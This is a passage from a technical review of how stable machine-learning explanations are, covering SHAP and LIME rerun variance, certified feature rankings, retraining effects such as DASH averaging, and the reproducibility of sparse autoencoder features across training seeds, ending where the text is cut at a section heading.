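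In the same experiment, SHAP's k-stability on the random forests was at least as high as LIME's in every churn and diabetes case, 96% of mobile phone cases and 74% of heart disease cases. Conti and colleagues also tested an explainer that returned random scores. LIME's k-stability was no higher than this random baseline's in 18% of churn cases, 10% of diabetes cases and 20% of heart disease cases, but it was always higher on the mobile phone data.

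The comparison's design favours SHAP, however. The fixed background removed one of SHAP's two sources of randomness, while LIME still drew new perturbed copies in every run. Both methods used the same sample size. When there are only a few input features, that can be enough for SHAP to evaluate every coalition, which removes its other source of randomness too. A test that redrew SHAP's background rows might have found a smaller advantage.

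Conti and colleagues also checked how many runs their measure needs. Using fewer than 50 generally made little difference, but on the mobile phone data, five runs made the scores look better separated than they were. A five-run test can therefore overstate how stable a ranking is.

### Text classifiers

The effect of coalition sampling is easier to see in text, because explainers often replace absent words with a blank padding token instead of values from background rows. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, used padding tokens this way with two classifiers based on BERT, a language model from Google. One classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other classified sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

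They explained 500 examples from each dataset with five explainer seeds and varied the number of coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between two runs, the number of top-five words the runs shared, and the time per example on one graphics processor.

| Coalitions | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top-five words | Yelp: seconds | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top-five words | MNLI: seconds |
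|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier studies typically used between 25 and 2,000 coalitions. With 200, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared about one of their five most important words. With 2,000, they shared about half, and the correlation was still just below 0.40, the minimum that Yang and colleagues consider acceptable.

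These figures also give a rough estimate of the computation needed for better agreement. The estimate assumes that the correlation between runs is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between words, as in the intraclass correlation. Four times as many coalitions should cut the noise variance to a quarter, which would raise the Yelp correlation from 0.37 to 0.70. The measured value at 8,000 coalitions was 0.63, so the estimate is somewhat optimistic. Starting from that measured value, the same assumption implies that a correlation of 0.9 would require about 42,000 coalitions and 11 minutes per review.

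Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases can determine a label, and that a random coalition is less likely to include all of a given phrase when the text is long. A longer text also has more words that could take each rank.

As with the tabular data, the size of the changes in scores was a poor indicator of how well the rankings agreed. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rose from 0.00 with 25 coalitions to 0.82 with 200, even though the rankings were almost unrelated at 25 and agreed slightly better at 200. The difference may be low at 25 because a regression with fewer data points than words gives every word a small score, so the scores can't differ by much.

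Yang and colleagues also tested Shapley Value Sampling, which adds words to the text one at a time in a random order and records how much each word changes the output. With 25 orders, it reached a correlation of 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. Each order requires a separate run of the model for every word, so the method took 184 seconds per Yelp review and 128 seconds per MNLI example. On MNLI, Kernel SHAP with 8,000 coalitions was equally stable and faster.

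### The cost of more samples

Drawing more samples of whatever varies between runs is the most direct remedy. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 to 1,600 rows for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. Agreement did not improve at every intermediate size on every dataset.

At the per-row speed of their 24-hour run, explaining one case with 1,600 rows would take about two and a half minutes. A lender could wait that long for a single refusal letter, but explaining all 9,000 cases would take 16 days on the same processor.

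Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the range of ranks for each input feature, along with how often it reaches the top three. When SHAP evaluates every coalition, its scores are a simple average over the background rows, so averaging five runs with 100 rows each gives exactly the same scores as one run on the 500 rows combined. The five runs take about as long as the single large run, and comparing them shows how much the scores vary.

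Choosing the background rows more carefully helped less consistently. Compress Then Explain (CTE) selects a small set of rows that together resemble the full training data. With CTE, the leading feature changed in 32% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, down from 43%, but the rate rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes.

For text, Yang and colleagues computed Shapley values for a set of training texts with the slow sampling method, then trained a second BERT model to predict those values from the text. The second model takes less than 50 milliseconds per example and always returns the same scores for the same text. According to Yang and colleagues, 5,000 training examples are enough for accurate predictions. Computing Shapley values for that many Yelp reviews, at 184 seconds each, would take about 255 hours, and a user must repeat the work for every new classifier.

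The second model doesn't sample, so its scores are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this study, reports that the predicted scores were more faithful to the classifier than those from Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions, but less faithful than those from the slower methods.

### Certifying the top of a ranking

More samples reduce the error, but they don't tell a user when to stop. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests that certify as much of a ranking as the data support. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the procedure then works down the list:

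1. Compute a score and a standard error for every input feature, and sort the features by score.
2. Compare the first feature with each of the others. For each comparison, calculate a p-value for the possibility that the other feature's true score is at least as high. The calculation allows for the fact that the first feature was chosen because it scored highest.
3. Take the largest of these p-values. If it is at most α, certify the first rank.
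4. Test the second feature against all those below it in the same way, then the third, and so on.
5. Stop at the first rank that fails, and report the order only down to the last rank that passed.

The probability that the certified order contains any mistake is then at most α. If the first test fails, the procedure certifies nothing.

When all the scores are independent and have the same standard error s, the largest p-value comes from the next feature in the ranking. If the observed gap to that feature is Δ̂, the formula reduces to

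$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

This p-value is twice the reversal probability from the swap formula, with the observed gap in place of the true one. For observed scores of 0.10 and 0.09, each with a standard error of 0.01, p is 0.48, so the order can't be certified. With four times as many samples and the same observed scores, p falls to 0.16, which is still above α = 10%. With sixteen times as many, p is 0.005 and the order can be certified.

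A user who needs the K most important features but not their order can use a variant that compares each of them only with the features outside the top K. This is often easier because close scores within the top K no longer matter.

Sampling until the test passes breaks its guarantee, because each new look at the data can produce a significant result by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a sequential test that remains valid however often the user checks. It calculates how many times more likely the data are if the observed order is correct than if it is wrong. The order passes when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted risk of missing a correct order. With α at 10% and β at 20%, the ratio must reach 8. Their algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, draws coalitions in batches until all of the top K ranks pass.

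This strictness makes the sequential test slow. An earlier version of the paper reports experiments with neural networks on five datasets and a limit of 50,000 samples. With α at 20%, SPRT-SHAP could certify the top three features for some cases in every dataset. With α at 10%, it could not reliably certify the top five for any of the cases tested. In the same version, the median number of ranks the tests could certify on German Credit was one at low error rates and two at 20%. For a substantial share of cases, the tests could certify one rank at most. A typical list of three or four reasons would therefore contain at least one whose position the tests couldn't certify.

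A second algorithm, StableSHAP, calculates how many more samples a doubtful pair of features needs and allocates them to that pair. In the earlier version, a similar method usually needed extra samples only for the top K features and the one ranked just below them. When Goldwasser and Hooker spread the same number of samples evenly over all features, the error rate exceeded 20% in a sizeable share of cases.

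The guarantee covers only the randomness included in the standard errors. If every coalition uses the same 100 background rows, the test can certify a ranking that holds for those rows but not for another 100. The theory also assumes independent, normally distributed, unbiased scores. Kernel SHAP's scores are somewhat correlated, though error rates in the experiments stayed within the chosen limits. Input features with exactly equal true scores should rarely pass the test, however many samples the user draws, and leaving them unranked is correct.

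### Fixed seeds and K-Means backgrounds

Fixing the explainer seed takes much less computation. If the seed controls all the sampling, every rerun on the same system gives the same explanation, so an auditor can reproduce the scores that a lender reported. But fixing the seed doesn't bring the scores any closer to the correct values. With the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, another set of background rows would still have produced a different leading feature about 43% of the time, and a lender who uses only one seed will not see this. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the explanation it prefers.

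K-Means backgrounds also make explanations more consistent across reruns, but by changing the background. The method groups the training rows into 100 clusters and represents each by its centre, with each value rounded to the nearest one in the data. Kernel SHAP then gives larger clusters more weight. Different seeds lead to similar centres, so the explanations hardly change.

Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used the full training data as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model class. For the decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-Means, the most repeatable method, but 6% with 100 random rows and 16% with CTE.

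The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because its sampled and full-data explanations added up to the same model outputs, and SHAP evaluated every coalition in both cases. Neither mismatched outputs nor coalition sampling can therefore explain the 89%. For some of the neural networks, the two explanations added up to different outputs, by as much as 0.22 for the FT-Transformer on this dataset, so part of the difference in their rankings may come from something other than the background.

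K-Means can change a ranking because a model's output for an average applicant may differ from its average output for real applicants. Suppose a tree refuses anyone with more than two late payments, and a cluster contains nine people with no late payments and one with ten. The tree refuses 10% of these people. The cluster centre has one late payment, so the tree accepts it and the refusal rate becomes zero. Every rerun that produces this cluster repeats the shift, so rerunning the explainer will not reveal it.

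## Experiments that retrain the model and explain it again

A bank that retrains its credit model may get a new version that predicts as well as the old one but relies on different input features. Rerunning the explainer on a fixed model can't reveal this. Researchers therefore train the same kind of model several times, changing only the training seed or the sample of training rows, and compare the explanations.

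The comparison is informative only if the models are about equally accurate. A badly trained model may rank the input features differently just because it missed a pattern that the others found. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), which compares several families of models for predicting the diameter of spun fibres, treats comparable accuracy as a precondition. The models should also share the same evaluation rows and, for SHAP, the same background sample. Otherwise the explanations can differ even when the models behave alike.

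### Networks for chest X-rays

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed of Durham University tested this by training a DenseNet-121 network on 77,483 chest X-rays to recognise edema, a build-up of fluid. They also trained several kinds of model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Between runs they changed the training seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of a network's units switched off at random during training).

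They explained each model with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. To compare models a and b, they trained a logistic regression to guess which of the two an explanation came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency over α pairs of models is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr|$$

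A consistency of 1 means that the regression could only guess, and 0 means that it was always right.

| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |
| Vote of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 81% | 0.34 |
| Basic neural network | Digits | 98% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99% | 0.22 |
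| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% | 0.94 |

A consistency of 0.33 corresponds to a regression that identifies the right network about 83% of the time. Integrated gradients gave even lower values, 0.17 for the X-ray network and zero for a convolutional network on the digits. The usual form of this method doesn't sample at random, so the explainer seed can't account for these differences.

But the measure is very sensitive. If one network gives a certain pixel a score of 0.300 on every image and another gives it 0.301, a regression can in principle tell them apart perfectly, even though the pixels may rank in the same order for both. The zero for ResNet-18 therefore doesn't mean that its explanations had nothing in common. For the X-rays, Watson and colleagues also mapped where two networks' scores differed in three sample images. They found differences in the lungs and heart as well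 as in the background, so at least some of the changes affected regions a doctor would care about.

Some of the differences between explanations may be warranted because the networks make different predictions. Two networks that each classify 76% of patients correctly could disagree about as many as 48% of them, if they never misclassified the same patient.

Watson and colleagues take the result for the support vector machine as evidence that randomness in training causes the problem in neural networks. This is plausible, but a support vector machine has essentially one best solution for a given dataset, so a new seed or a new order of the same images should hardly matter. A new sample of training images could change that solution, but the experiment didn't test this.

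### A hundred splits of each dataset

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, varied the training data on a much larger scale. For classification and regression, they randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70% training and 30% test rows, trained a new model on each training set and ranked the input features. Any two of these training sets share 70% of their rows on average. The study also covers clustering and dimension reduction, which don't involve explaining a model's predictions.

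They compared 14 ways of ranking input features. Six take the ranking directly from the model, for example from the coefficients of a linear regression. The other eight are post hoc methods, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens the model's predictions. One of their measures of agreement is average overlap, which works like rank-biased overlap but gives every depth down to k the same weight. In the five-item example with a top-3 overlap of 0.5, the two runs share the top item, one of the top two and two of the top three, so the average overlap is (1 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.72.

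Most methods had low stability, and the rankings were less stable for classification than for regression. Stability also depended heavily on the combination of method and data. On a DNA sequencing dataset called DNase, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. It is unclear why. The random forest may have relied on the same few input features each time, or permutation importance may have given many features a score of exactly zero, which can make a method look stable if the software always breaks ties in the same order. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models such as linear regression weren't reliably more stable than complex ones.

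Gan and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models have more stable explanations. Within each dataset, they compared the methods' accuracy and stability, and found a significant relationship on only two datasets. On one of these, a genetic dataset with 71 rows and 4,088 input features, the relationship arose because the neural networks scored almost zero on both accuracy and stability. When they compared each method's results across datasets, they found no significant relationship after correcting for multiple tests.

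Their evidence does not justify their conclusion that accuracy and stability have no association. The comparison across datasets covers at most 13 classification and 13 regression datasets per method, too few to detect a moderate relationship. Within a dataset, most methods were about equally accurate, which leaves little variation in accuracy to compare with stability. The weaker conclusion that an accurate model can still have an unstable explanation is well supported, because methods with similar accuracy differed considerably in stability on five classification datasets.

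### What "unstable" means in the survey of 77 datasets

*The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable rankings in 52 of 77 public datasets, or 68%. For each dataset, 20 XGBoost models were trained with different seeds, which determined the 80% of rows and columns each tree could use. TreeSHAP then computed a global ranking for every model from the same 500 rows, so the differences should come from the models rather than from the explainer or the evaluation data.

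For every pair of input features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, the survey calculated the share of the 20 models that ranked the pair in the less common order. It classified the whole dataset as unstable if this share exceeded 10% for any pair.

Under this definition, a dataset counts if as few as three models rank one pair of input features in a different order from the rest. The pair can be anywhere in the ranking, so a swap between 80th and 81st place counts as much as a swap between the top two. The preprint's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey doesn't measure changes in the top feature.

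The definition also makes datasets with many input features more likely to count as unstable, because they have many more pairs of features and any one pair can make the dataset unstable. The survey found instability in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 input features and in 93% of those with 20 or more. Closer scores probably also explain part of this difference.

The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models give the survey a power of only 32%. That matches the chance that a single pair with a true rate of 10% will have at least three dissenting models out of 20. A dataset with ten such pairs would almost certainly qualify. A pair with a true rate of only 5% still meets that threshold by chance 7.5% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent pairs with that rate meets it 79% of the time. The survey can therefore overcount as well as undercount, and the preprint's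 estimate of 75–85% for the true figure has no clear basis.

The share of unstable pairs is more informative. The preprint gives this for 11 datasets, counting all pairs and not just the correlated ones:

| Dataset | Input features | Pairs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two classes) | 4 | 6 | 0% |
| California Housing | 8 | 28 | 4% |
| Adult Income | 14 | 91 | 11% |
| German Credit | 20 | 190 | 25% |
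| Communities and Crime | 126 | 7,875 | 38% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 435 | 39% |

Elsewhere the preprint describes California Housing as a dataset where instability isn't a genuine concern. The dataset has one unstable pair of input features, and it would count as unstable in the survey if those two features were sufficiently correlated.

### The fixed test set

The preprint compared fixed and varying test sets on the Breast Cancer data. Fixing the split into training and test rows cut the number of unstable pairs from 162 (37%) to 102 (23%). The preprint attributes about 63% of the instability to the models and the rest to the evaluation data.

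Besides the change in training rows, the two counts may differ in how they define an unstable pair. The highest flip rate with the fixed test set was 0.51. That rate must be the share of pairs of models that disagree, because the less common order can't occur in more than half of the models. Under this definition, three out of 50 models with the less common order are enough to exceed 10%. If the other count used the share of models with that order, six were needed, and the true reduction was larger than reported.

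Another experiment varied only the training rows. With XGBoost's random sampling off, 50 models trained on different 80% subsets of the data had 45 unstable pairs. Changing only the seed, with random sampling on, gave 67. Changing either the rows or the seed is therefore enough to make rankings unstable, although the preprint's description of the instability from changing the data as "comparable or greater" doesn't fit these counts.

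### The replication of published rankings

The Breast Cancer data describe cell nuclei from 569 tumours, and many papers have used them to demonstrate SHAP. The preprint reports an attempt to replicate such published rankings with its own 50 XGBoost models. In this dataset, "worst" means the average of the three largest values in a sample.

| Pair of input features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
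| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

The preprint labels all four orders "published as stable" but names no study that published them. It therefore shows that these orders are unreliable in its own models, not that any particular published result failed to replicate. The models also had different test sets, which may explain part of the flip rate.

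How much the swapping matters depends on what a study claims. Radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of a nucleus, so a claim that large nuclei indicate cancer could hold despite every swap in the table, while a claim that perimeter matters more than area would depend on the training run. Correlated features don't always swap. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because their importance differs more.

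According to the preprint, an unstable ranking can still faithfully describe the model it came from, but it should not be treated as a finding about the data.

### Retraining compared with explainer sampling

If both the model and the explainer vary, the variance of an attribution score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) = \mathrm{Var}_f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi \mid f]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi \mid f)\bigr]$$

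The variance of an explanation comes partly from differences between the retrained models f and partly from differences between repeated explanations of the same model. Suppose retraining contributes a standard deviation of 0.02 and the explainer 0.01. A single explanation then has a standard deviation of 0.022. Averaging ten explanations of one model lowers this only to 0.020, but averaging one from each of ten models lowers it to 0.007.

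Hwang and colleagues compared how much disagreement between explanations came from retraining the model and how much came from the explainer's choice of background rows. They changed the training seed while keeping the explainer's setting fixed, then changed the background seed while keeping the model fixed. On German Credit and Diabetes, with 790 and 313 training rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement, with exceptions for some model classes. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, with about 36,000 training rows each, changing the background rows caused more.

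This is consistent with models varying more when they have less data to learn from. But the comparison also depends on the sampling budget, which was 100 background rows in all these runs. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows greatly reduced disagreement between explanations of a fixed model. A larger background would not have made the retrained models more alike, so retraining might then have become the more important source of disagreement there too.

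The two seeds also don't fully separate the sources of disagreement. The training seed controlled model selection as well, so retrained models may have differed in settings such as tree depth. On German Credit, but not Diabetes, the uncontrolled sampling of coalitions also added explainer noise to the disagreement between models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* found a similar result on the small Breast Cancer dataset. Across 20 neural networks trained with different seeds, 87% of pairs of input features were unstable. When the preprint explained one network 20 times with different background samples, 11% of pairs were unstable with samples of 50 rows and 4% with samples of 200. A lender that retrains its model on a small dataset like German Credit could therefore fix the sampling problem behind Alice's two lists and still have the larger source of disagreement.

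### High agreement in football data

Retraining doesn't always change a ranking much. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest and a neural network with each of five seeds, using almost 5,400 matches from the top five European leagues. The models predicted the goal difference from 17 counts of match events, such as shots on target, successful passes and saves. For each trained model, they ranked the events by mean absolute SHAP score.

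On held-out matches from the same leagues, the mean Spearman correlation between the feature rankings from two seeds was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. With 17 input features, these correlations mean that a feature typically moves about 0.7 places in the ranking for random forests and 2.1 places for neural networks.

Random forests have an advantage here because each one already averages many trees, which removes much of the randomness of training. The seed for the neural networks also selected SHAP's background rows, while the random forests used an explanation method without this sampling, so the gap between 0.990 and 0.909 may reflect the explainer as well as the model. The two model types were about equally accurate, with average errors of 1.20 and 1.18 goals.

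Tsai and colleagues then used the same models to explain 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The correlation between random forests stayed at 0.988, but for the neural networks it fell to 0.231. That is a typical shift of six places, compared with about seven for two unrelated rankings.

Nobody retrained the five networks on university matches, so the fall in agreement came entirely from applying them to different inputs. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that university football has no settled hierarchy of what decides a match. A simpler explanation is that the networks had learned similar patterns for professional matches, but nothing in their training made them agree about very different matches. The random forests' near-perfect agreement on the same 17 matches also counts against the paper's interpretation.

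That agreement doesn't make the random forests' ranking correct for university football. Tsai and colleagues compared it with a ranking based on how much the prediction moved when one event count changed. The correlation was only 0.42, compared with 0.93 for professional matches. A ranking that is stable across seeds can still depend heavily on the choice of explanation method.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

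When retraining is the main source of variation, the obvious remedy is to average explanations over retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls its averaging method DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP).

The preprint recommends at least 25 models and says this brings the flip rate below 1%. In real data on Taiwanese credit card customers, however, the bills of two consecutive months still swapped places 16% of the time with 25 models. For the features worst perimeter and worst area in the Breast Cancer data, the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 models and zero for averages of 50.

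The zero is an artefact, because the experiment trained only 50 models and so produced only one average of 50, with no other to compare it with. If 45% of single models reverse the order of the two scores, the average gap between the scores is only about 0.13 times the standard deviation of their difference. Averages of 50 new models would still reverse the order about 18% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 160 models per average.

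Averaging can't settle the order at all if two input features are truly interchangeable. However many models go into it, each average puts either feature first about half the time. To decide when to report a tie, DASH calculates

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

where Δ̄ is the average difference between two features' scores and σ̂ is the standard deviation of that difference across the M models. If Z is below 1.96, DASH reports a tie. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate implies a Z of about 0.9 with 50 models. By its own rule the preprint should report a tie, although it describes the order as resolved.

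With enough models, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant and the tie disappears. Ties can also make features hard to rank, because A may tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks clearly above C. The preprint suggests reporting one total for each group of correlated input features, with a note that the order within the group is unstable. This works well when one feature's weight rises as another's falls. If monthly and annual income have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.3 and 0.7 in the next, their total is 1 in both.

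*RoSHAP* (2026) also combines the results of repeated training, but uses the spread of the scores in its ranking. It resamples the data with the bootstrap and estimates the distribution of each input feature's SHAP score. Under mild conditions, the combined score approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, so estimating the distribution takes much less computation. Input features rank higher when they are active, strong and stable.

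This is useful for choosing a short list of features. In the paper's experiments, models built on the selected features predicted about as well as models with all of them. But rewarding stability could be misleading when features are correlated. If monthly income is important in some retrained models and annual income in others, both have unstable scores and could drop down the ranking, even if income is what matters most. The accuracy of the smaller models wouldn't reveal this as long as another selected feature carried similar information.

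### Explaining a deployed model or the data

An averaged ranking may not describe any model in use, which is a serious problem for a refused applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. A lender deploys only one of these models. If that model refused an applicant mainly because of her salary, a letter based on the average could name her bonus instead, which would be wrong even though the average is more stable.

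A lender could avoid the problem by deploying the average itself. Shapley values are linear in the model, so with a shared background sample, the score for a model that averages the outputs of M models is the average of their scores:

$$\phi_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\Bigr) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m)$$

The averaged explanation would then correctly describe the model that made the decision, but M models would have to run for every applicant. This doesn't apply to DASH's global scores, which average absolute values. If one model gives an applicant's age a score of 0.2 and another gives it −0.2, the average of the absolute values is 0.2, but the combined model gives age a score of zero.

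The objection is much weaker for scientific claims. A researcher who reports that cell perimeter predicts cancer better than cell area is making a claim about tumours, using the model only to investigate them. Gan and colleagues argue that such a finding isn't acceptable if it fails in repeated experiments. If training with another seed reverses the ranking, the researcher has no good reason to prefer the published ranking, however faithfully it describes the original model.

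Changing the seed is a fairly weak test of such a claim, because every model still learns from the same rows. A ranking can stay the same across all seeds but change with a new sample of patients, so a claim about patients in general should also hold when the training data are resampled. Even a ranking that passes this test may not identify a cause. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia models that relied on a metal token that radiologists had placed in the X-ray image. The token indicated the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others. Models retrained on other samples from the same hospitals could easily learn the same shortcut, and an average of their explanations would then rank the token highly every time.

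## Resampling studies of sparse autoencoders and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability methods also depend on random choices. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to interpret another network, so it has its own training seed. If two SAEs with different seeds give different results for the same model, the difference comes from the explanation method. Circuit discovery usually involves no training, but its results depend on the sample of prompts.

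### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A language model represents each token as a vector of activations at every layer. The individual numbers in this vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector h as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

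The encoder computes z, which has one entry for each learned feature and shows how strongly that feature is active. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the decoder adds up the active directions to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps z sparse, often the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activation strengths. TopK SAEs don't need the penalty because they keep only the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

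The user of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses its dictionary size and sparsity. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, each activation vector has 768 numbers. An SAE with a dictionary of 16,384 learned features and k = 64 describes each vector with at most 64 of those features. Explained variance measures how closely the SAE reconstructs the vectors, and equals 1 for a perfect copy.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many local minima, and the initial weights affect which one the SAE reaches. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the same activations about equally well with different dictionaries.

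### How many learned features reappear

The order of learned features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must match features before comparing two SAEs. They usually compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is almost never a coincidence. The two features may still respond to somewhat different text.

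Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

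Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. The share of learned features that appeared in only one SAE fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would still have no match after eight comparisons. The chance must therefore differ greatly between features.

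Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each learned feature reappears in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 learned features and k = 64. They took one SAE as the reference and, for each of its features, calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. This share is the feature's reappearance rate.

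The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52% of learned features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In another comparison with apparently the same settings, Gerasimov and colleagues report 45% stable and 8% unstable. They describe the group between stable and unstable as relatively small, but it includes more than a third of the dictionary in both comparisons. With only two SAEs, whether a learned feature in this group counts as shared may depend on the second seed.

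### Why the figures are 30% and 75%

The two figures measure nearly the same thing, because the mean reappearance rate is also the average share of learned features that have a match in another SAE. The gap between the figures must therefore come from differences between the experiments.

| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Where the activations come from | Share with a match in another SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
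| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Feedforward network | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Feedforward network | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Residual stream | At least 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 16,384 | Residual stream | About 75% |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and a feedforward network is one of the components that add to it. The 54% is a lower bound. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of learned features at layer 7 of a Pythia 160M model were stable, each with a match in at least 95% of the other sparse autoencoders.

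The two Pythia rows use nearly the same model and the same dictionary size, but their figures differ by at least 12 percentage points. Model and dictionary size therefore can't explain the whole difference between 30% and 75%.

One-to-one matching explains little of the gap between the two studies. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour rule with the Hungarian algorithm, the set of matched learned features hardly changed. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same share with either method. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the count, but it is unclear by how much. The studies also used activations from different parts of the model and different training text. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion in the other study. They found that longer training increases agreement,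 so this difference would have narrowed the gap.

Dictionary size has no consistent effect on reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary barely changed the stable share of features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On layer 7 of Pythia, increasing the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 10% to 47%. Larger models don't always have less reproducible dictionaries. At layer 7 of Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, 65% of learned features were stable with a dictionary of 16,384.

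Stability also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Average active learned features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

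The L1 penalty gave by far the most reproducible dictionary but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, matched the explained variance of the last TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features, though more features were active per token. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell before levelling off at about 8%.

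### What the unstable learned features contribute

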